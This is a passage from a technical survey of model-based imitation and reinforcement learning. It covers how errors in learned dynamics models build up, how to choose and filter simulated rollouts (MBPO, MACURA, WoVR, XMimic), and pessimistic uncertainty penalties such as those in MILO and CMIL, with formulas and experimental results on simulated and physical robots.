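Penalising departures from a reference policy's actions may work better. From the same starting policy, Kieto tried several changes that might stop the collapse. Removing a bonus for random behaviour made no difference, and removing the penalty for dying delayed the collapse by about ten updates. Penalising departures from the starting policy's actions prevented it. The starting policy could supply an action in any state, whereas demonstrations contain no expert actions for states the expert never reached. A cloned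 policy can supply the missing actions, as in Han and Yilmaz's robot experiments, but they are unreliable in states far from the demonstrations.

These results do not show how much imitation protects against model error, because neither Park and Yang nor Kieto tested this directly. A direct test would be to train policies in the same faulty model, some with the task's reward and some with a discriminator's, and compare how far each policy's performance in the model exceeded its real performance.

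MB-AIL's guarantees assume that one of its candidate models is exactly right. To see what happens when this is not quite true, Li and colleagues ran a simpler imitation test with a faulty model, again using their 9-by-9 grid and its table of $Q$-values. The reward was 1 for any state-action pair in the single demonstration and 0 otherwise. The researchers picked some cells at random, and whenever a move led to one of them, they changed the recorded next state to the bottom-left corner before updating the table.

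Performance stayed strong when only a few cells were wrong and fell as their number grew. This is better than a worst-case bound would suggest, since the learner's information about moves into those cells was completely false. But the test covers only one kind of error. The false transitions sent the learner back to the start, so it had every reason to avoid those cells, and on an open grid a detour around a few cells adds few steps. A harder test would have the false transitions lead to states near the goal, creating shortcuts that do not exist. The learner was also a much simpler program than MB-AIL, so the result does not show how well MB-AIL would perform with a wrong model.

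### The best share of simulated data

A simple estimate illustrates the tradeoff in how much weight to give each source when simulated data are biased and real data are scarce, but it is not a rule for setting up a training loop.

Suppose that a learner wants to estimate one number, such as the average score of an action. Real data give an estimate that is right on average but has variance $v$. The model can produce unlimited simulated data, so its estimate has almost no variance, but it is wrong by a fixed bias $b$. With weight $w$ on the simulated estimate and $1-w$ on the real one, and independent errors, the expected squared error is

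$$(1-w)^2v+w^2b^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best weight:

$$w=\frac{v}{v+b^2}.$$

For $v=0.01$ and $b=0.1$, the two sources are equally reliable and the best weight is one half. The expected squared error is then 0.005, half of what either source gives alone. With 100 times more real data, $v$ falls to 0.0001, the best weight on simulated data falls to about 1%, and the simulated data reduce the error by only about 1%. Keeping the weight at one half would make the error about 25 times as large as with real data alone.

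The example holds the bias fixed, but in a Dyna-style loop new real data also improve the model. If 100 times more data cut the bias from 0.1 to 0.01, the best weight would still be one half. Simulated practice therefore remains useful as long as the model improves about as quickly as direct estimates do. It loses its value when the model stops improving, for instance because its network is too small to represent the dynamics.

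Training a policy differs from the example in two other ways. The model learns from the same real data, so the two errors are not independent. Training also pushes the policy toward actions whose value the model overestimates, which makes the bias larger for the actions the policy favors. Both are reasons to give simulated data less weight than the formula does. Dyna-AIL's equal numbers of real and simulated updates may be reasonable at one stage of training and wasteful or harmful at another.

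### Training the model on whole trajectories

Most models are trained on single real steps, much as policies are in behavioural cloning. During a rollout, however, the model predicts from its own earlier predictions, which may be unlike the states in its training data. The model can therefore suffer from covariate shift, just as a cloned policy can.

In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu, Li and Yu (2020) proposed training the model the way GAIL trains a policy. They run the policy that collected the real data inside the model. They train a discriminator to distinguish real triples of state, action and next state from simulated ones, and train the model to produce triples that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. This penalizes the model for small errors that make later states diverge from the real ones, because the discriminator receives those later states too.

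Their bounds compare the two kinds of training. When a policy $\pi$ differs from the policy that collected the data, the gap between its real and simulated totals is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_1}+\frac{2\sqrt2\,R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}$$

for a model trained on single steps, and

$$\frac{2\sqrt2\,R}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\epsilon_2}+\frac{2\sqrt2\,R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}$$

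for one trained on trajectories. Here $\epsilon_1$ is the average KL divergence between real and predicted next states, and $\epsilon_2$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and simulated distributions of triples. The largest KL divergence between the two policies' actions in any state is $\epsilon_\pi$.

Only the model's part of the bound improves, growing with the effective horizon instead of its square. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=1$, the coefficient on the square root of the model's error falls from about 14,100 to 283. This comparison overstates the improvement because $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ measure different things. The error $\epsilon_2$ already includes errors that build up along a trajectory, so it can be large even if each prediction is nearly right.

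The term for the difference between policies still grows with the square of the horizon. At the same settings, this term alone exceeds the largest possible gap once $\epsilon_\pi$ passes about 0.00005. A learner that improves on a poor starting policy will soon differ from it by more than that, so the loop must keep collecting data with newer policies.

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on three simulated robots, using 20 recorded trajectories for each model. They compared the data-collecting policy's total reward in each model with its real total. The models trained on trajectories had smaller errors on all three robots. On HalfCheetah, the model trained on single steps overfitted its data and did not improve. Since the test used the policy that had collected the data, $\epsilon_\pi$ was zero. They trained no new policy in the models, so the test does not show whether a learner would exploit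 the trajectory-trained models less.

Kieto's game suggests that training a model on its own rollouts is not enough. The game's model also learned from its own predictions, over spans of up to 4,096 steps, though without a discriminator. It still predicted far too many falling towers in games the policy played, until the model had trained on similar games.

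## Choosing the start and length of simulated rollouts

Prediction errors build up along a rollout, so a simple way to limit them is to stop early. If each simulated step has a 1% chance of a serious error, 95% of 5-step rollouts will have no serious errors, compared with 61% of 50-step rollouts and 13% of 200-step rollouts.

Short rollouts hide delayed consequences, however. A drifting car may take 30 steps to leave the road, and a 5-step rollout ends while it still looks safe. The learner then has to rely on a value function $V$, which estimates the future reward from the state $s_k$ where the rollout stops. For a rollout of $k$ steps, the estimated total reward is

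$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_{k-1}+\gamma^k V(s_k).$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the steps after a 5-step rollout carry 95% of the total weight. That share falls to 61% for a 50-step rollout and 13% for a 200-step one. (These match the earlier percentages because both are powers of 0.99.) A 5-step rollout is usually accurate but depends almost entirely on the value function, which may be wrong. A 200-step rollout depends much less on the value function but usually contains a serious error.

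### Branched rollouts

If every rollout starts at the beginning of an episode, the learner can practise step 200 only after the model has predicted the first 199 steps. A *branched rollout* instead starts from a state recorded in real data and runs for a few steps. Many short rollouts can cover a long episode, so their length no longer depends on the task's horizon.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, built the reinforcement-learning algorithm MBPO (model-based policy optimization) around this idea. MBPO learns from rewards and uses no demonstrations. It regularly retrains an ensemble of neural networks on all the real data, and between retrainings it repeats three operations:

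1. Take one real step with the current policy and store it.
2. Pick stored states at random and run the current policy for $k$ simulated steps from each. A randomly chosen network from the ensemble predicts each step.
3. Update the policy on the simulated steps, typically 20 to 40 times for each real step.

MBPO trains on each simulated step separately, so it uses the value function after every step, regardless of the rollout's length. Longer rollouts still help because they start from stored states that older policies reached, and a few more steps bring the current policy closer to the states it would reach by itself.

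Janner and colleagues derive a limit on how far a policy's total reward in branched rollouts can exceed its real total. One version simplifies to

$$2R\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right],$$

where $R$ is the largest reward at any step. The largest total variation distance between the current policy's actions and those of the data-collecting policy is $\epsilon_\pi$, and $\epsilon_m$ is the model's one-step error on states the current policy visits. As $k$ grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows.

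Adding a step to a $k$-step rollout lowers this limit whenever $\epsilon_m<\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a model error half as large as the policy change, the best length is 69 steps. If the model error is nine-tenths of the policy change, the best length is 11 steps. If the model error is larger than the policy change, the formula gives a best length of zero.

A more cautious version assumes that the model's error on the new policy's states is its error on the old data plus $2\epsilon_\pi$. Since that sum always exceeds $\epsilon_\pi$, the best rollout length is zero even for a model with no error on the old data. To see whether this was too pessimistic, Janner and colleagues trained models on one policy's data and tested them on increasingly different policies. The error rose, but more slowly for models trained on more data. Justifying branched rollouts therefore requires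 measuring how well the particular model generalises.

The main test of rollout length for MBPO used Hopper. The best schedule lengthened rollouts from one step to 15 during training, but using one-step rollouts throughout kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, even though the researchers considered the model accurate enough for them, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. Giving SAC, the policy-learning algorithm inside MBPO, a similar number of updates without simulated data helped only slightly, so extra updates alone do not explain the gain. On the four-legged Ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million.

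MBPO also showed little sign of model exploitation. A trained policy's total rewards in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated on Hopper, and the model tended to underestimate the real total across the tasks. Kieto's policies did exploit their model, but in much longer rollouts.

All of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Imitation methods such as DITTO have used similar rollouts, but the best length may differ. In adversarial imitation, value estimates go out of date as the discriminator's reward changes, which favors longer rollouts, but the discriminator's unreliable scores in unfamiliar states favor shorter ones. Dyna-AIL learned erratically on Hopper with 50-step rollouts, which suggests that length still matters in imitation, but the best setting for MBPO is only a starting point for imitation methods.

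### Letting the length vary

Whoever sets a fixed schedule has to anticipate how quickly the model will improve, and the schedule gives every rollout at a given point in training the same length. A driving model may predict straight roads accurately long before it can do the same for sharp bends, so a single length will be too short for the straights or too long for the bends.

Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, developed MACURA, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that ends a rollout when the networks in its ensemble disagree too much. Each network predicts an average next state and a spread around it. MACURA measures the difference between every pair of predictions and averages the results:

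$$u(s,a)=\frac{2}{E(E-1)}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{f<e}D(\mathcal N_e,\mathcal N_f).$$

Here $E$ is the number of networks, $\mathcal N_e$ is the prediction of network $e$, and $D$ is a variant of the Jensen–Shannon divergence that is quick to calculate. The rollout continues while $u$ stays below a threshold $\kappa$, for at most ten steps.

The threshold adjusts itself during training:

$$\kappa=\frac{\xi}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat u_k.$$

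In each round $k$ of rollouts, MACURA computes $\hat u_k$, the 95th percentile of the disagreements at the first simulated step. It averages $\hat u_k$ over all $K$ rounds so far and multiplies the average by $\xi$, which the user sets for each task, to get the threshold for ending a rollout. The first step is a sensible reference because it starts from a real state. If $\xi=1$ and disagreement stays steady from round to round, about one rollout in 20 ends before adding any data.

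On the simulated humanoid, high values of $\xi$ led to model exploitation, as expected, but low values also made learning unstable. Frauenknecht and colleagues suggest that a strict threshold makes the range of simulated data too narrow, which causes the value function to overfit. Keeping $\kappa$ fixed also destabilised learning.

MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO on most tasks, but only part of this advantage came from adaptive rollouts. MACURA also added random variation to its real actions, while MBPO in the main comparison did not. Without that variation, MACURA did substantially worse on the humanoid. Disagreement among the networks can also fail to reveal errors. If none of the networks receives the road's friction as an input, they may all make the same wrong prediction about braking, and the rollout will continue.

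Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Enhanced Model-Based Policy Optimization*, train one model to predict what follows a state and another to predict what came before it, so rollouts can run forward or backward. Their algorithm, DEMBPO, chooses the direction and length of rollouts by estimating how quickly errors will accumulate. DEMBPO also changes model training, so its overall gains over earlier methods do not measure the benefit of adaptive rollouts alone.

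### Filtering simulated steps

Another approach is to run long rollouts and delete the doubtful steps. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *When to Trust Your Data*, find the nearest real state to each simulated one and discard the simulated step if the distance exceeds a threshold. Unlike stopping a rollout early, this can remove a step from the middle and keep a later one. MBPO can use the remaining steps because it treats each one separately, but a method that takes derivatives through the whole rollout, such as V-MAIL, needs an unbroken sequence.

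They tried a fixed threshold and one that changes during training. The changing threshold at first keeps only the first step of each rollout, then accepts a growing share of the simulated data until it keeps everything in the last episode. MACURA's threshold fell during training in its humanoid tests, but the two results are compatible because the thresholds are set on different measures. As a model improves, its networks can agree more closely even on states farther from the real data.

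On a pendulum-balancing task, standard MBPO needed more real steps with 10-step rollouts than with one-step rollouts. MBPO with the filter and longer rollouts needed fewer real steps than standard MBPO, even with a single network instead of an ensemble. That result is an average over ten runs. The gains on Walker2d and HalfCheetah are much weaker evidence because each comes from a single run.

In these experiments the filter compared only states, not actions. In a driving task, it would keep a simulated step that started in a familiar position even if the policy turned the wheel harder than anyone had in the recordings, and the model is likely to be wrong about such turns. The distance also depends on the units. Recording speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second makes differences in speed count 3.6 times as much relative to differences in position.

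### Starting near decisive moments

A robot's success often depends on a brief event, such as its gripper closing on a cup. After a long simulated approach, the model may predict a successful grasp where the real gripper would miss. Starting the rollout just before the grasp gives the model's errors less time to accumulate.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied this to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The policies first learn by behavioural cloning, then improve by reinforcement learning inside a video model, where a classifier rewards predicted images that show success. For each task, the researchers choose a moment close to when the cloned policy typically starts to fail, and begin some rollouts there. The video model receives the four most recent recorded images and the first image of the episode, which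 helps keep the scene's layout stable.

WoVR was tested on four groups of ten tasks from LIBERO, a simulated robot benchmark. The table gives average success rates for policies that began with either one demonstration per task or the full set of demonstrations.

| Training | One demonstration | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 40.5% | 88.1% |
| Cloning, then practice in LIBERO | 44.6% | 89.7% |
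| Cloning, then WMPO, an earlier world-model method | 50.9% | 92.4% |
| Cloning, then WoVR | 69.5% | 96.0% |

All three forms of practice used 2,500 real episodes per group of tasks, so WoVR made much better use of the same amount of real interaction. It also closed about 60% of the gap between cloning from one demonstration and cloning from the full set. Practice replaced some of the missing demonstrations, but it required thousands of real episodes and a classifier trained on examples of success.

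The choice of starting point explained only a small part of the gain. On two of the four groups, full WoVR raised average success from 50.0% to 82.5%. When all rollouts began at the start of the episode, success was still 79.7%. Data from the improved policy made a somewhat larger difference. To update the video model, WoVR collects 1,500 episodes with the cloned policy and another 1,000 after the first phase of practice. Collecting all 2,500 with the cloned policy reduced success to 77.5%. Before the model was updated, success inside it could keep rising while real success lagged behind.

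On physical robots, WoVR raised average success from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise AgileX arm. Each average covers three tasks with 30 trials per task.

A single starting point may not be enough for a long task. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the successor to WoVR, divides such a task into stages. Rollouts start from recorded states at the beginning of each stage, and each stage has its own success classifier and rollout length. In the main test task, a two-armed robot packs a phone in a box, which takes about 700 steps, or 70 seconds. The robot positions the box, puts the phone in, turns the lid and passes it to the other gripper, and closes the box. The simulated rollouts lasted 144 to 256 steps, depending on the stage.

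The researchers ran 20 real trials for each version, all from the beginning of the task:

| Simulated practice after cloning | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| From the task's start, rewarding only full success | 50% |
| From the task's start, rewarding each stage | 55% |
| From one chosen moment | 50% |
| From stage entries, in proportion to how often full rollouts reached them | 20% |
| From stage entries, equally often | 75% |

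With only 20 trials, the difference between 75% and 55% is four successes and could be due to chance. The difference between 75% and 20% is much less likely to be. The 75% and 20% versions both started from recorded stage entries and used rollouts of the same length, so how practice was divided among the stages seems to matter a great deal. With proportional sampling, the robot closed the box in 4 of the 18 trials that reached the last stage, compared with 6 of 7 after cloning alone and 15 of 16 with equal sampling. Since one policy handles every stage, training mainly on the earlier ones may have damaged its skill at the last.

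Predictions that began at the start of the task overestimated success more and more in the later stages, while those that began at the start of a stage stayed closer to the real results. Shorter rollouts also cut the time for each policy update from 121 minutes to 28. In a separate test on six shorter real tasks, Zhou and colleagues raised average success from 39.2% to 55.8%, using 100 demonstrations and 120 real practice episodes per task.

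Dividing a task into stages requires people to define the stages and record suitable starting states. It can also hide delayed consequences. A robot might put the phone in the box at an angle that passes the stage's test but makes the lid harder to close. If the rollout ends when the phone is in the box, training doesn't teach the policy to correct the angle.

### Why 32 steps worked for motion clips

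Longer rollouts can work when the task limits drift. In *XMimic and XSoma*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to imitate 40 clips of human movement, about two and a half hours of data. The clips show how the body moves but contain no motor commands, so the policy has to learn the commands through practice. XMimic runs 32-step rollouts from recorded states and uses a value function to estimate the return after those steps. Like V-MAIL, it updates the policy by taking derivatives through the model.

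XMimic learned all 40 clips in 0.86 minutes on four graphics processors. The clip gives the policy a target at every step, which keeps rollouts close to states in the real data. It also makes later rewards easier for the value function to predict, because the robot should keep following the clip. Having plenty of data probably helped too. The simulator ran 4,096 robots in parallel, and the model trained continually on their recent experience. A team with one physical robot could not update its model as quickly.

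XMimic took the 32-step setting from an earlier system, BlinkMimic, so these results do not show that 32 steps is the best length. Its 3.7-fold speed advantage came from more efficient computation and three additional processors. XMimic's results come only from simulation.

Bohlinger and Peters' other system, XSoma, has no clip to follow. It uses reinforcement learning to learn to walk over rough ground at a commanded speed. It did not learn to avoid falls with 32-step rollouts, but it did with 48 steps, about one second of walking. Adding a value function slowed learning or made it unstable. XSoma reached its target with an eighth as many real steps as FastSAC, which does not use a model. It could use these longer rollouts partly because the model had to predict only the robot's motion, while the program calculated the rewards, falls and terrain height exactly.

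### When to shorten or lengthen rollouts

The clearest reason to shorten rollouts is that the policy's success rises in the model but not in real tests. Replaying recorded actions can show when the model's predictions become inaccurate. The model starts from a recorded state and receives the actions that followed, and its predictions are compared with the recording. If objects drift or disappear after 40 steps, rollouts should normally end before then. Kieto's results suggest that this test should include recent episodes from the current policy.

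Longer rollouts are worth trying when the model's predictions remain accurate but the policy keeps making mistakes whose consequences appear after the rollout ends, as happened with falls in XSoma. The number of steps should depend on how long those consequences take to appear, because the duration of a step varies between tasks. XSoma's 48 steps last about one second, while 144 steps in the phone-packing task last more than 14 seconds. If the policy fails late in a task because it rarely practises that part, changing the starting states will probably help more than lengthening every rollout.

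MACURA became unstable both when its threshold was too loose and when it was too strict, so unstable learning alone does not show whether to shorten or lengthen rollouts. Comparing predicted and real rewards over the same number of steps can help tell the two cases apart. If predicted rewards are much higher than real ones, shorter rollouts are the safer change. If the rewards match but the simulated states cover only a narrow range, longer rollouts or more varied starting states may help.

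## Keeping the policy where the model is accurate

Shortening rollouts limits how far errors build up, but a policy can still go directly to states where the model is wrong, as in the gravel example, where one bad prediction caused all the damage. A complementary method lowers the reward wherever the model's prediction is uncertain, so the policy learns to avoid those states. Theorists call this *pessimism* because the learner treats an uncertain outcome as a bad one. MB-AIL is optimistic instead, and tries uncertain actions so that the next real episode can correct its model. Pessimism is usually safer for a learner that cannot collect more data, because it never gets that correction.

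### MILO: a few expert samples and many poor recordings

Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, developed MILO for a team that has a few samples of expert behaviour and a large set of recordings of less skilled behaviour. During training, the learner cannot question the expert or act in the environment. MILO has three steps:

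1. Train a model on the recordings, each of which contains a state, an action and the next state.
2. Build a penalty $b(s,a)$ that is large for state-action pairs unlike those in the recordings.
3. Train a policy inside the model to match the expert samples and avoid the penalty:
$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big[\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\hat\rho_\pi}\big[f(s,a)+b(s,a)\big]-\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D_e}\big[f(s,a)\big]\Big].$$

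MILO uses costs instead of rewards, so lower totals are better. The discriminator $f$ gives each pair a cost between 0 and 1. The first average is over the pairs the policy visits in the model, and the second is over the expert samples $\mathcal D_e$. Without $b$, this is the same kind of adversarial objective as GAIL's, but with the policy run inside a learned model.

In theory, the penalty is $b(s,a)=H\min(\sigma(s,a),2)$, where $\sigma(s,a)$ is an upper bound on the model's error. This error is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and predicted next-state probabilities, or twice the total variation distance. The penalty scales with the horizon $H$ because one wrong prediction can affect the rest of the episode. With $H=100$, $\sigma(s,a)=0.01$ gives a penalty of 1, equal to the maximum cost the discriminator can assign to a step.

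Nobody knows $\sigma$ for a neural network, so MILO estimates it from *ensemble disagreement*. Four networks train on the same recordings from different random starting weights, and the penalty is the largest distance between any two of their predictions. On a familiar stretch of road, they might predict that a car ends up 0.29, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31 metres right of centre, a spread of 0.02 metres. On gravel, which the recordings don't include, they might predict −0.4, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a spread of 1.3 metres. The practical version of MILO also includes a behavioural-cloning loss, which keeps the policy's actions close to the expert's on the expert samples.

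### What the error bound requires

Chang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the learner's real total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

$$8H^2\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\rho_E}\big[\min(\sigma(s,a),1)\big]+2H\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{2n_e}}.$$

The first term depends on the model's average uncertainty over the pairs the expert visits. The second depends on the number of expert samples, $n_e$, and the number of candidate costs, $|\mathcal F|$. The proof assumes that the candidates include the task's true cost, that the policy class includes the expert's policy, and that $\sigma$ never understates the model's error.

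Take a 100-step task with 1,000 expert samples, 1,000 candidate costs and $\delta=0.05$. The expert term is

$$200\sqrt{\frac{\log 40{,}000}{2{,}000}}\approx 14.6,$$

on a scale where the largest possible total cost is 100. The model term is 80,000 times the average uncertainty, so it matches the expert term only when that average falls to about 0.00018. At 0.00125 the model term alone reaches 100, and the bound gives no information. Collecting four times as many expert samples would halve the expert term to 7.3 but leave the model term unchanged.

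For a task the size of the 47-cell maze, with four moves per cell, Chang and colleagues' formula for $\sigma$ guarantees an uncertainty of 0.00018 only after more than 600 million recordings of each move on the expert's path. The number is this large because the formula has to allow for moves with random results. In a maze where every move always has the same result, one recording of each is enough. The bound is therefore more useful for showing where accuracy matters than for deciding how much to record.

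The expert term in Chang and colleagues' bound grows in proportion to $H$, while the cloning bound they compare it with grows with $H^2$. Foster and colleagues' later analysis weakens this contrast, because cloning can also avoid growth with $H^2$ if it uses the same network at every step. MILO's bound also assumes that the expert samples are independent. Ten demonstrations of 100 steps contain 1,000 pairs, but because neighbouring steps are so similar, these pairs carry less information than 1,000 independent samples.

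### Partial coverage

Because of the penalty, the model term involves only the expert's path, even though training may try policies that go elsewhere. Suppose that, whichever candidate cost applies, model errors and penalties make the expert's cost at most 5 points higher in the model than in reality. The learner could always choose the expert's policy, so the policy it chooses has a cost in the model at most 5 points above the expert's real cost. The penalties are also large enough that no policy has a lower cost in the model than in reality. The learner's real cost is therefore at most 5 points above the expert's, apart from the sampling error in the second term.

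What the recordings must contain follows from this argument. Park and Yang's coverage factor compares the recordings with every policy the learner might choose. MILO's compares them only with the expert:

$$C_E=\max_{s,a}\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho(s,a)},$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of pairs in the recordings. If the expert spends 2% of the time on a bend that makes up 0.1% of the recorded steps, $C_E$ is at least 20. *Partial coverage* means that this ratio is finite, so the recordings include whatever the expert does but may omit everything else. In tasks with a finite number of states, the main part of the model term grows with $\sqrt{C_E/n_o}$, where $n_o$ is the number of recorded steps. If the recordings contain the expert's most neglected pair a tenth as often, the team needs ten times as many of them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the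 same relaxation for learners that have a reward, where pessimism lets them compete with any one policy that the data cover well.

In the gravel example, Park and Yang's factor was infinite because the recordings contained no gravel. The expert drives around the gravel, so $C_E$ can still be finite. The model may still predict a safe crossing, but if the networks' predictions for it disagree, the penalty discourages the policy from crossing.

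Pessimism does harm if the recordings miss part of what the expert does. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even when their true value is high. An imitation learner is then penalized for the behaviour it should copy. One precaution is to add the demonstrations to the model's training data. MILO cannot do this because its expert samples do not include the next state. Ordinary demonstrations are complete sequences, however, and Park and Yang added them to their training data.

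### MILO on five simulated robots

Chang and colleagues tested MILO in MuJoCo on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. Each robot had a million recorded steps, mostly from a policy that scored between 25% and 66% of the expert's total. They drew very few expert samples, only 100 state-action pairs on Humanoid, at random from 100 expert episodes.

MILO came close to the expert on three robots and beat cloning on all five. One cloning baseline trained on the same data as MILO, both the recordings and the expert samples, but could not imitate the expert because it could not distinguish good actions from poor ones. MILO also beat ValueDICE, an imitation method that the researchers adapted to learn from recordings alone.

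These results are weaker evidence about complete demonstrations. Chang and colleagues used scattered samples because, they explain, cloning works well on these tasks even with one full demonstration. MILO also matched or nearly matched the expert on every robot from one full demonstration, but it could save little data if cloning did well too. But Park and Yang's cloned policy reached only 0.15 of the expert's performance on Hopper with one demonstration, so the apparent saving depends heavily on how well the cloning baseline performs.

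Chang and colleagues tested the effect of pessimism by setting the penalty to zero. On Hopper and Walker2d, learning became less stable and the final policy was generally worse. This is direct evidence that the penalty helps, but the right weight may be hard to find. The weight was the only setting that varied between robots, and it ranged from 0.0000001 on Walker2d to 0.0005 on Humanoid, a 5,000-fold difference. A team can try several weights if it can test policies in the real environment, but otherwise it has no equally reliable way to choose.

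A further test used recordings from weaker policies, one that scored roughly half as much as the original and one that acted at random. The table gives MILO's score as a share of the expert's, and the last column shows the results with the random policy's recordings.

| Robot | Original recordings | Weaker policy | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
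| HalfCheetah | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

HalfCheetah's score fell from 0.96 to 0.01 with the weaker recordings, while Ant's stayed near 1. Chang and colleagues attribute the general decline to lower coverage, but they did not measure coverage, and the score of the policy that made the recordings is only a proxy for it. A low-scoring policy that visits many different states may cover the expert's path better than a higher-scoring policy that always takes another route. The weaker Ant policy may have visited most of the expert's states, while the weaker HalfCheetah policy may never have run fast enough to reach them. Comparing each expert sample with the nearest recorded steps would test the coverage explanation more directly.

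Park and Yang's experiments separate varied recordings from narrow ones. The varied set came from a policy that learned slowly until it reached about half the expert's score, so it contained behaviour of many kinds. The narrow set came from a random policy. They also ran an adversarial learner with the same code and settings in the real simulator. With one demonstration, the scores as a share of the expert's were:

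| Robot | Cloning | Practice in the real simulator | Model from varied data | Model from narrow data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Walker2d | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.32 |

Training with the model required no fewer demonstrations than real practice. It replaced that practice with a million recorded steps, with almost no loss in performance on Hopper but a large loss on HalfCheetah. With 30 demonstrations, training with a model learned from narrow data did slightly worse than behavioral cloning on both robots, so when demonstrations are plentiful, a model with poor data coverage can be worse than no model.

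Park and Yang also found that the score depends heavily on where rollouts start. With three demonstrations on Hopper, the score was 0.78 when rollouts started from recorded non-expert states, 0.36 when they started from expert states, and 0.21 when they started from the usual start of an episode. The order was the same for the other two robots. The model had trained mainly on the non-expert states, so rollouts from those states started where its predictions were best.

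### When the networks agree and are wrong

A penalty on disagreement, like MACURA's stopping rule, misses any mistake that all the networks share. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measures how serious this is with the rank correlation between disagreement and error, which is 1 if ranking predictions by disagreement gives the same order as ranking them by error, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. The correlation was 0.678 on states and actions like those of the policy that performed the task, but only 0.027 under random actions.

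A penalty could still work despite the second figure. If disagreement were high for nearly all random actions, the penalty would keep the policy away from them even though it could not rank them. A more worrying result from the same study is that the predicted states moved towards the training data while the real ones did not. A model with this fault may predict that a strange action leads back to a familiar state, where the networks agree again. Combining disagreement with a measure of similarity to the training data ranked errors better than disagreement alone.

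Disagreement also becomes less informative as a rollout gets longer. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 between disagreement and physical error one step ahead, on situations like the training data. A prediction from the worst quarter had higher disagreement than one from the rest about 80% of the time. By steps 11 to 15, the correlation had dropped to about 0.2. Disagreement and error both grow with the number of steps, and with all steps pooled, the step count alone ranked errors as accurately as disagreement did. Penalizing disagreement late in a rollout may therefore add little benefit over stopping the rollout early.

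Some methods measure uncertainty by the spread of outcomes their networks predict. In *MOPO* (2020), a pessimistic method for reinforcement learning, each network predicts an average outcome and a spread, and the penalty is the largest spread. Park and Yang used the same measure. The spread reflects real randomness as well as uncertainty from limited data. On a road with gusting wind, a perfectly accurate model predicts a wide spread, so the penalty discourages the policy from driving there even if the expert does so every day. MILO's penalty compares only average predictions, so it largely avoids this problem.

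*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares several such measures and notes that all of them are substitutes for the model's true error, which can't be calculated without knowing the true dynamics. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) cites evidence that no single measure works best in every environment. *MOPO* recommends a larger weight if the measure understates the true error and a smaller one if it greatly overstates it. A team can check for either problem by comparing the measure with the model's actual errors on held-out recordings, but this check doesn't cover regions that the recordings never reach.

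### Caution while still collecting data

Pessimism can also help a learner that continues to act in the real environment. Kolev, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Imitation Learning with Conservative World Models*, argue that ordinary reinforcement learning explores too much for imitation, because the demonstrations already show where the policy should go. Their method, CMIL, builds on the same group's V-MAIL and trains a policy from camera images. They bound the imitation gap by

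$$\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}D_{TV}(\hat\rho_\pi,\rho_E)+\frac{\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\hat\rho_\pi}\big[D_{TV}(P,\hat P)\big].$$

This resembles the bound in *Beyond Conservatism*, but it averages the model's error over the pairs that the policy visits in the model instead of those it visits in reality. The learner can generate the simulated visits itself, as many as it needs. It still does not know the error at each one, so CMIL substitutes ensemble disagreement and uses the reward

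$$r(s,a)=\log D(s,a)-\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)-\alpha\,u(s,a).$$

In CMIL, $D$ estimates the probability that a pair came from the expert, the reverse of the convention in GAIL. The disagreement $u$ is the standard deviation of the networks' average predictions, and Kolev and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10. With $D=0.8$, the reward is 1.39 with no disagreement, 0.89 with a disagreement of 0.05, and −0.61 with a disagreement of 0.2. A step with $D=0.4$ and no disagreement has a reward of −0.41, so the policy gets more reward from this reliable step than from the one with a disagreement of 0.2, even though it looks less like the expert's.

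The penalty applies only to simulated steps, because the learner observes the outcome of a real step and doesn't need to predict it. Real steps also provide data that improve the model, so places where it was once uncertain can lose their penalty, which cannot happen in MILO. But a cautious policy may not visit the places where new data would improve the model most.

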